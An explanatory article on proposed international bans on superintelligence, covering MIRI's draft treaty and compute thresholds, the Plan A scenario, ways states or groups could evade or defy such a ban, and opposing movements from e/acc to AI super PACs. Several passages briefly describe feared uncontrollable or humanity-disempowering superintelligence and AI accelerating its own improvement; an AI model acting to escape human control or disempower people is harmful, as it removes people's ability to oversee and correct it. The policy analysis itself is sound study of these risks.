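# Movements and states that would resist a global ban on advanced AI

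## What a global limit on advanced AI would forbid, and who could refuse it

A global limit on advanced AI would be an agreement among states to stop or slow the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. Its advocates fear that people could not control a superintelligence, and some of them expect human extinction if anyone builds one with present methods. They have written detailed plans in which the United States and China lead and the rest of the world follows. Some governments, companies and private groups would presumably reject such a limit, and nobody can say from experience how it would fare against them. The evidence consists of the plans, measurements of today's AI industry and the record of older treaties, especially those on nuclear weapons.

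### Training, chips and FLOP

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Computers set these numbers through training, instead of engineers writing them by hand. The model processes a mass of examples while a program repeatedly measures how far the output falls short and adjusts the numbers to improve it. A long first phase, pre-training, gives the model general abilities. Post-training then adapts it to particular uses.

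Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a question. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, so anyone who has the model's file can use it with far less hardware than its developers needed. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and governments cannot recall the copies by passing a rule later.

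Developers train AI models on clusters, which are groups of specialised chips joined by fast links so that they work as one computer. They can also spread the training of one model across several sites, which is called distributed training. Inference runs on the same chips as training. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's computing between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research, all of which draw on one stock of chips. A regime therefore cannot tell from the presence of chips alone whether their owner is breaking the rules.

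Specialists measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion operations. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, but the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year as researchers find better methods. This trend, called algorithmic progress, is a problem for every plan that relies on a fixed compute limit.

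### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would likely be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) provides a treaty text with commentary. The ban would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. The MIRI researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the treaty limits compute, which inspectors can count.

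| Training run | Treatment under the draft agreement | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
| DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Four times the limit | About eight years |
| Grok-3, over 10^26 FLOP | More than a hundred times the limit | More than 200 years |

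Planners commonly measure computing hardware in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. The times in the table are based on its speed. At the 8-bit precision that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. A well-run training job gets perhaps half of that, so 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days.

The limit is so strict that the developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, could not legally train it again. The leading American companies had already used far more computing power. According to the research group Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3 became the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and the trend pointed to around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The ban would leave existing models in use, since many have open weights and nobody could withdraw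 them, but it would cap the post-training of older models at 10^23 FLOP, which would stop their owners from improving them much.

Counting operations helps only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft agreement allows a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents only in a declared and monitored facility, and governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster of that size. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of roughly that size, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the text. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables, which would let a data centre run models but hardly train them.

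The 16-chip limit is a compromise. It is high enough to spare hobbyists and low enough that a banned run would take impractically long on unmonitored hardware. According to the paper, even this limit would probably be hard to police, and a lower one harder still. Policing new chips would probably be easier, because the supply chain is so narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines this work requires.

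Better training methods would weaken a cap on compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient each year. If that rate held for five years, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, a scale that no known developer had reached before 2025. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, distributed training that could escape monitoring, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, stays legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, but they see no way to hold capability down by limiting only the hardware.

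An Executive Council would hold authority, starting with two members, the United States and China, and making proactive decisions only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track the chips, keep a list of approved training methods and propose new thresholds as the technology changes. In an emergency, its head could change a threshold immediately, for thirty days. A training run in the monitored band would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

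An earlier version of the text distributed power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same FLOP limits but a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states, which would decide mostly by majority. The November text lets the two founders admit others at their discretion. Two governments can act faster than fifteen, but Russia, France and Britain lose a guaranteed seat, and every other state loses the chance to be elected to one. Most of the world would therefore accept inspections and limits without a vote on them, which gives a reluctant government one more reason to stay out.

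Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and expect negotiators to revise them. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Plan A

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his group, the AI Futures Project, also want the United States and China to lead, but they would let AI advance under supervision. Their *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about a deal called Plan A, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the two governments reach the deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Superintelligence arrives that year, rather than in 2030 as it would have without the deal.

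Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes a scenario in which the United States makes only good choices while every other country behaves naturally and cheats when it would benefit. The deal therefore has to work between governments that expect the worst of each other. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through customer records and the size of the buildings that house them, then move them into licensed data centres that both sides can audit. The planners project that this would capture 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment needed for the audits would take another year or two to develop.

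Once the chips are monitored, training resumes under a capability limit that both countries raise together. The companies stay in business but must publish their algorithms and training methods, an arrangement called "Total Research Transparency" in the scenario. They do not publish the weights of the strongest models. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes the scenario's reasons, which are that secret projects could use the published weights to start an uncontrolled acceleration of their own and that anyone could remove the safeguards. In the scenario's default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms the best human experts.

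Plan A requires far more computing power than the draft agreement would, so a defector could seize more if the deal collapsed. The planners' remedy, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, is for each side to build its new data centres where the other's forces could reach them quickly. China would build in Canada and the United States in Mongolia, and each side would destroy its own chips rather than let the other capture them. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Plan A's safety in a breakdown depends on this arrangement, which no state has ever accepted for such a valuable industry.

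The two plans differ on how long a treaty can last. The AI Futures Project expects even a well-made total pause to collapse within a decade or so and set off a new race, and it wants to use the years of cooperation to study capable AI under guard. It grants that a full pause would be better if the deal were stable and if stronger systems did little for safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that researchers will solve the safety problem quickly, with or without AI assistance, and consider it an irresponsible gamble to build stronger systems in the hope that they will help. They also worry more about other countries. In Plan A, the rest of the world joins later in exchange for a share of the benefits. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture", because no third country could do much with AI anyway. Scher and colleagues think one of them probably could within a couple of years, so their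 ban has to bind everyone.

### Four ways to refuse

A state can refuse to join. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Because a non-member has no treaty obligations to violate and no duty to admit inspectors, detecting banned work there would achieve little. The coalition can only make membership attractive and restrict the non-member's access to the means of developing advanced AI. The draft agreement tries to do both by allowing members to buy chips and applying a presumption of refusal to sales to everyone else. Non-members could still rent time in members' monitored data centres. The restrictions would immediately affect a country without a chip industry, but would have much less effect on one that already owns large clusters or makes its own chips.

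North Korea signed the 1970 treaty, then left it and acquired the bomb. A state that withdraws from an AI agreement also becomes a holdout, but it keeps whatever it gained as a member, which could include monitored chips, factories and trained staff. The main concern is then breakout time, the interval between open defection and completion of the forbidden system. The draft agreement requires twelve months' notice, during which the coalition may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. Sales of chipmaking machinery need the Council's unanimous consent, even between members, because a factory keeps producing for years after its owner leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan shortens breakout time by allowing chips to exist, which they accept so that people can keep using current AI. If governments instead dismantled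 the chips and the supply chain, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. A notice period restrains only a government willing to observe it. If a state left suddenly, the coalition would have to rely on physical control of the hardware or on pressure, from sanctions up to the use of force.

The covert violator stays in the treaty and cheats. Plan A describes a scenario in which China opens nearly all its data centres to auditors while a secret project runs on the hidden remainder. Export bans don't stop this, because the violator is a member in good standing and may buy chips like any other. The coalition needs early evidence from short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and its own spies. Gan models the problem with a follower six months behind a leader that has halted. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would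 need less than six, because both countries would have kept adding chips. These figures rest on assumed inputs, including compute that doubles every six months, but the mechanism is general. If the stock of chips grows during a pause, the coalition has less time to respond to cheating.

The draft agreement's Executive Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the agreement expects both to use, and on every party's right under the agreement to act against an attempt to build superintelligence.

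An underground group does banned work in secret inside a state that enforces the ban. Scher and colleagues mention private citizens who assemble loose chips into a cluster above the limit. Sanctions on the state would punish the wrong party, because its government wants the group caught and has police to do it. Enforcement is domestic and relies on sales records, informants and criminal penalties. A private group has no army to guard its building and no ministry to hide its electricity bill, but it may be small enough to go unnoticed. Under the draft agreement, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales but would not have to register every chip, on the expectation that few will remain loose once the larger clusters are registered.

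These categories can overlap. A government that knowingly shelters an underground group becomes a covert violator, because the draft agreement requires each party to prevent banned training by anyone in its jurisdiction. If a company in one country hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, the agreement makes each of the three governments responsible for its own part. It gives members less control over researchers who move to a holdout, where no member's police have jurisdiction. The coalition then has to bargain with or coerce a state that never agreed to the rules.

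## The case that the limit must bind every country

Advocates of enforcing a ban on states that never agreed to it think that a superintelligence beyond human control would threaten people everywhere, whichever country built it. Most dangerous products hurt the people who use them or live nearby, so each country can set its own rules for them. MIRI (2026) says that if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. A government that accepts this cannot protect its citizens by regulating only its own companies.

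### Why one holdout would be enough

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that if both countries paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough figures measure how soon a follower would reach the point where the leaders stopped. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how far that point is from superintelligence. They also seem to assume that a follower would keep up its pace with no leader left to learn from. A partial pause might therefore delay superintelligence for longer than the figures suggest, but it would leave the outcome to whoever continued.

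A partial ban could even make matters worse. In a reply to critics, MIRI's governance team concedes that careful countries would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead, so the lead could pass to the developers least likely to take precautions. A member that still had its own chips might then leave the agreement and join the race if it doubted that the coalition could stop a foreign project.

Holdouts could also weaken the coalition even if they never came close to building superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them, and each member's share would be largest at the start, when few countries had joined and many needed watching. Small countries would find this hardest, since they have smaller economies and less developed intelligence services. Companies outside the coalition would avoid the cost of compliance and could undercut companies inside it, which would then have a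 reason to lobby against membership. MIRI's team fear that reluctance to join "could be contagious", because even a responsible company would be wary of accepting limits that its foreign competitors ignored. Joining could presumably spread in the same way, as every new member shares the cost of monitoring and removes a source of unregulated competition. The team therefore want the major economies to join early and do much of the monitoring while it is most expensive.

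### Why most states might join

Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, some of them reluctantly. Most countries that own many advanced chips depend on one or both powers for trade and technology, so refusing would hurt them. Members would be safer because inspectors would check that their rivals were not secretly building superintelligence, and they would keep access to permitted AI. The coalition could impose sanctions on governments that still refused. Above all, the researchers expect governments to want an agreement once they understand the danger.

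All of this is a forecast. The same researchers write that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, will join only if the agreement serves their interests. These states are also more able than most to develop AI without help, so the coalition would have the least leverage over some of the countries that matter most.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want the AI agreement to have at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Four states acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by a non-member about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, matching the nuclear treaty's record would not be enough, and the coalition would have to prevent the remaining non-members from building dangerous AI.

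Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates any treaty. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### What Article I requires

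Under Article I, the central promise of the draft agreement, each party must refrain from developing superintelligence, prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and avoid work that would "materially advance" toward it. The agreement includes the last duty because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

The duty toward non-members is lighter. A party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-member states. A government could therefore comply with Article I without sending forces, as long as it did not obstruct reasonable efforts by others. The article does not define "reasonable", and separate articles cover disputes and protective action. This makes membership easier for a small or neutral country. It also leaves most of the work to the states willing and able to do it, which in practice would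 mean the United States and China.

The equivalent article of the nuclear treaty is weaker. It forbids the nuclear-armed members to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire the bomb, but a government could keep that promise while obstructing efforts to stop a third country. Scher and colleagues consider this insufficient for a technology that nobody can be allowed to build even once. They cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a weapon early. That protocol prohibits the use and transfer of such lasers, but it is not meant to stop everyone from testing them or making one by accident.

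Article I also allows only members to own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, so in law this clause mainly restrains members, who must not supply outsiders. But Article II counts unauthorised development above the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. In practice, a non-member that trained a large model for its hospitals could therefore face measures that every member had promised not to impede.

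### Yudkowsky's argument for lawful force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in April 2026 that only states acting through law could enforce such a ban. He made the argument soon after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He wanted to dissuade activists from violence and to answer opponents who claimed that believing AI threatens human extinction must lead to violence.

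Yudkowsky argues that in a well-run state, force comes from a short list of known authorities under rules that people can learn. Even if the rules are unjust, people can avoid the force by obeying them. Private violence frightens people because it offers no such assurance. He thinks a ban on superintelligence should work like a law. Governments would announce in advance what they would stop, so that everyone could comply and, ideally, nobody would have to use force. He applies the same reasoning to foreign governments, and would accept a conventional air strike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed. He wants the threat to be explicit because wars have started when leaders misjudged what others would fight over, as Saddam Hussein may have done before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

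Yudkowsky's main argument against private violence is that it would not work. If the head of one AI company tried to stop, the owners would appoint someone else. If the company closed, its researchers would find other jobs and its competitors would buy the chips. He contrasts this with campaigns against coal, where blocking one power plant means slightly less carbon dioxide in the air. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the lives at risk, because the remaining researchers would reach the same result slightly later. Violence would also reduce public sympathy for the movement. Yudkowsky notes that some accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, had taunted activists for not resorting to violence, and he infers that they expected to benefit from it.

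The point about replacement is persuasive while many companies compete, but it also counts against lawful measures that cover only one country. Yudkowsky accepts this. When the backers of a proposed national halt to new data centres asked for his opinion, he replied that a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. The backers later added to their proposal a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

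His comparison with domestic law is weaker. The draft agreement lets every party act against an attempt to build superintelligence, so a holdout would face many possible enforcers rather than a few. Force would also be predictable only if the coalition treated an ally's violation like an enemy's. The United States and China could each block a joint decision, which makes equal treatment hard to guarantee.

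### Campaigns and bills for a ban

According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers and public figures, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories came from across American politics and included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement was easier to agree on than a treaty because it did not specify how governments would enforce the ban.

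ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, has drafted legislation. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Miotti (2026), proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty. Members could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter other countries from building superintelligence. Miotti mentions more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of the danger and called for binding limits, though these may stop short of a ban.

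Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 and summarized its provisions in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The same month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British parliament. ControlAI had written the draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, with help from a parliamentary lawyer.

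| Text | What it would ban | Penalties | Provisions on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence, until the conditions on safety and public support hold | None | None |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | A US policy of seeking agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere |
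| ControlAI's draft for Britain | AI that could damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Up to life in prison; company fines of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | A duty to seek a worldwide ban, with measures to induce other states to join |

The American bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. It counts an AI as superintelligent if it matches humans across many tasks, whereas MIRI uses the term for a system far beyond human abilities. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly human level. The ban could therefore apply to systems that companies already sell. The British draft would make it a crime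 to substantially automate AI research, even if nobody had yet built a superintelligence.

Both bills would mainly restrict activity at home. ControlAI's draft exempts work that takes place wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a company could legally move its research abroad. If the American bill passed and no other country followed, the result would be the unilateral pause that Scher and colleagues expect to gain about six months, plus any delay from export controls. The sponsors treat domestic law as a first step toward a treaty, and a government that has restrained its own companies can more credibly ask others to do the same.

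Neither bill was close to becoming law in autumn 2026. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. Bills from individual British MPs rarely pass without government support.

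### Shared belief and the means to act

Even if a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, a global ban could be enforced only if enough governments believed in the danger and together had the means to stop the rest from building one.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that a government that understood the threat would have no reason to race, since it would be racing toward its own destruction. They think people who expect defection are imagining a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They grant that such a leader might take the gamble, but they think the real odds are far worse.

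Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and they argue that even this should be enough to justify a halt. In a simple expected-value calculation, a leader who sees a 10 percent risk will decline to build superintelligence only if he considers extinction more than nine times as bad as success would be good. At 5 percent the ratio rises to 19. Many leaders would still decline, but one who expects a rival to build it anyway has less reason to, because abstaining would not remove the risk. Fear of extinction alone would therefore unite governments that think it almost certain, as Yudkowsky does, much more reliably than governments that accept the lower estimates.

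Governments had not reached that level of agreement by September 2026. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reported that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, had declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The declaration shows concern among a minority of the UN's 193 members, and a government can support human control without supporting a ban.

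The nuclear record is less reassuring than advocates suggest. Miotti notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea has never used its bombs against its enemies. Both examples are about states not using nuclear weapons. But advocates argue that building a superintelligence would itself be the catastrophe, so the closer comparison is with acquiring the bomb, which North Korea did despite international opposition.

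MIRI's governance team say that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", though they also believe that one reckless project could undo everyone else's restraint. The two claims are compatible if the countries that join the ban can deny the necessary hardware to those that don't. Besides the chip designers and factories, the members would control the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from two South Korean companies and one American one. The team think that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete. This reasoning is strongest for small countries that depend on imports. It would be much weaker if China refused to join, because China already has many chips and is slowly trying to reproduce every step of the supply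 chain.

These means may also weaken with time. Miotti warns that, without a ban, better algorithms and hardware could within a few years make it possible to build superintelligence with too few resources for anyone to monitor. MIRI's team, who assume a ban already restricts research and chip sales in most countries, expect that a holdout with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Both conclude that governments should act soon, which means acting on a prediction of danger that many people still reject.

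## Movements that reject a ban and how they might resist

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence range from people who look forward to the end of human dominance to investors who want light regulation. Almost all of them work within the law. The most alarming forecast of where the dispute could lead comes from Hugo de Garis, a retired Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains in Japan, Belgium and China. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) thought it likely that the main political question of the next century would be who or what should be the dominant species on Earth.

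### Cosmists against Terrans

De Garis gave the full argument in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as his earlier book. He assumed that chips would shrink until, by about 2020, a single atom could store one bit. A machine the size of an asteroid could then process 10^52 bits a second, compared with his estimate of 10^16 for a human brain. He called such machines artilects, short for artificial intellects. He predicted that as household robots got smarter every year, people would ask whether to limit their intelligence, and political parties would form over the question. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects, almost as a religious duty. "Terrans" would want to stop them, for fear that artilects would come to see people as pests. A smaller party, the "Cyborgs", would hope to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains.

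De Garis expected the quarrel to become a war because no human army could defeat artilects once they existed, so the Terrans would have to act before any were built. He predicted that they would assassinate company heads and burn robot factories, then stage a coup in a future world government and purge the Cosmists. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves, and he estimated that the war would kill billions of people.

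Much of this is weak. Commercial chips came nowhere near one bit per atom by 2020. De Garis also concedes that speed is not intelligence, since the supercomputers of his day nearly matched his figure for the brain without being intelligent. He estimated the death toll by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, though no war since 1945 has come close to that trend. His evidence that humanity would split about evenly was a vote among the audiences at his own talks. He also assumes that the Terrans would have to kill the Cosmists, whereas the draft agreement would take away the Cosmists' chips.

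De Garis's point about timing has held up better, because advocates of a ban also think superintelligence can only be stopped before somebody builds it. That is why Yudkowsky would accept an air strike on an illegal data centre. De Garis was also right to look beyond enthusiasts. He expected the Cosmists' strength to come from the profits of a huge industry and from the American and Chinese defence ministries, neither of which could let the other get ahead.

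### Accelerationists and successionists

The closest thing to a Cosmist party began on Twitter in May 2022, when a user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name makes fun of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI safety. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos said in a 2023 discussion, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded the chip company Extropic.

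Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their best argument is against central control. They compare a civilisation to a population under natural selection, citing the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness, and conclude that a society adapts faster when it tries more things. Regulators, they argue, have incomplete information and a crude model of what a rule will do, and they suppress variety to make their job manageable. If those in charge are corrupt, the damage spreads to everyone under them. The draft agreement is open to this objection because it would let two governments decide what the whole world may research.

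But selection works by letting failures die out while the rest survive. That supports variety in chip designs or business plans, but it doesn't reassure anyone if a single failure could kill everyone, so the argument will persuade only people who already think that superintelligence is survivable. Jezos and bayeslord also infer what people should do from what nature favours. They want to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that capture ever more energy. A reader replied in a comment under the essay with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the ecosystem could use the nutrients in her body.

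In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a simpler argument that does not rely on physics. AI could prevent many deaths, he said, so more people would die if it were slowed. This is a real drawback of any ban. How much weight it deserves depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and on how much of the medical benefit would come from the narrower AI that the draft agreement leaves legal.

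Successionists go further and expect or hope that AI will replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The two views overlap. Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos calls himself a post-humanist who thinks intelligence must leave biology behind to reach the stars. Turing Church's sympathetic *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* agrees that minds will eventually have to move to new physical forms, but still calls for people to spread through the solar system this century.

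Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward, gives the most careful version of the argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four premises: humanity has no single authority or shared view of how the world should be run; researchers will work out how intelligence functions; they won't stop at the human level; and, over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable, and he urged people to see it as their own achievement. A working global ban would refute the first premise and suspend the third, so Sutton is predicting that nobody can make a ban last more than he is objecting to one.

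### Open weights and the right to compute

Advocates of open weights have a more modest aim. They want publication to stay legal so that a handful of companies and governments don't control the technology. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), which more than a thousand people signed, argued that open models let outsiders find flaws and that hasty regulation tends to concentrate power. The point about power is a strong objection to both plans, because the draft agreement would put the world's largest clusters under two governments and Plan A would keep the strongest weights secret. The point about flaws is weaker, because finding a flaw in published weights doesn't withdraw the copies people already have.

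Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, is the best-known scientist on this side. He gave the keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw (2026) took from the keynote that fears about AI are overblown and probably serve to bring in rules that would destroy open alternatives.

LeCun denies the danger that a treaty like the one Miotti proposed in June 2026 would address. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He gave his reasons at a press event in Seoul that October, reported in Korean in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). LeCun said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces what people already know, and that developers can tune language models to withhold dangerous answers.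 He argued that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity. He also said that with proper safety standards, AI development is safer than building jets.

LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is a large one, because AI research consists mostly of those two fields. If machines are already original in them, they may be able to speed up their own improvement, which is the path advocates of a ban fear most. Those advocates can also use the comparison with jets, since jets are safe partly because regulators can ground them, and a crash kills only those on board or nearby. Still, if LeCun is right that progress will stay gradual, governments would have time to act on evidence instead of forecasts, and a ban would be much less urgent.

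"Right to compute" campaigners argue that because people think, speak and work with computers, the state should have to justify limits on computers as strictly as limits on speech. In April 2025, Montana became the first American state to write this into law. Under its Right to Compute Act, any state government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, offers a version of the act to other states.

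Such laws could not stop a national ban. Federal statutes and treaties override state law, the Montana act protects only lawful purposes, and a court that accepted the danger was real would surely find a compelling interest. But the laws could make a ban harder to enforce. The federal government cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, and many states have allowed the sale of cannabis for years while it remained a federal crime. A state that opposed the ban could likewise refuse to let its police help federal agents search for computing clusters.

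### Industry money and the 2026 elections

The best-funded opponents of strict regulation are investors and executives, who work mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws. A ban on superintelligence would be far stricter than the rules it was founded to oppose.

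The network began in August 2025 and had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another leading donor. The network's model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily against a few critics in 2024 and left many other politicians afraid of becoming the next target.

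In March, three Republicans whom Leading the Future had supported with at least $500,000 each won their primaries, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described their seats as all but safe. The group also spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th District. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

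Leicht had warned in the spring, in *Failing the Future*, that the attack on Bores was a mistake even if it worked. He argued that a campaign of fear needs defeats that only the campaign can explain, and that the attack had brought Bores attention, donations and allies. Leicht thinks accelerationists should propose moderate rules of their own before angry voters force harsher ones on them.

Events in the autumn supported much of this. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described AI super PACs changing tactics under a bipartisan backlash. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing the same analysis, reported that they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent heavily in only one competitive race, putting $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina.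 She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, one of the three winners from March, also lost.

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 seats across the cycle, according to Stan. Wins are a poor measure of what this spending achieved. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto groups pad their records by giving small sums to candidates who were certain to win, and most of Leading the Future's general election money also went to safe seats. Sam Altman conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

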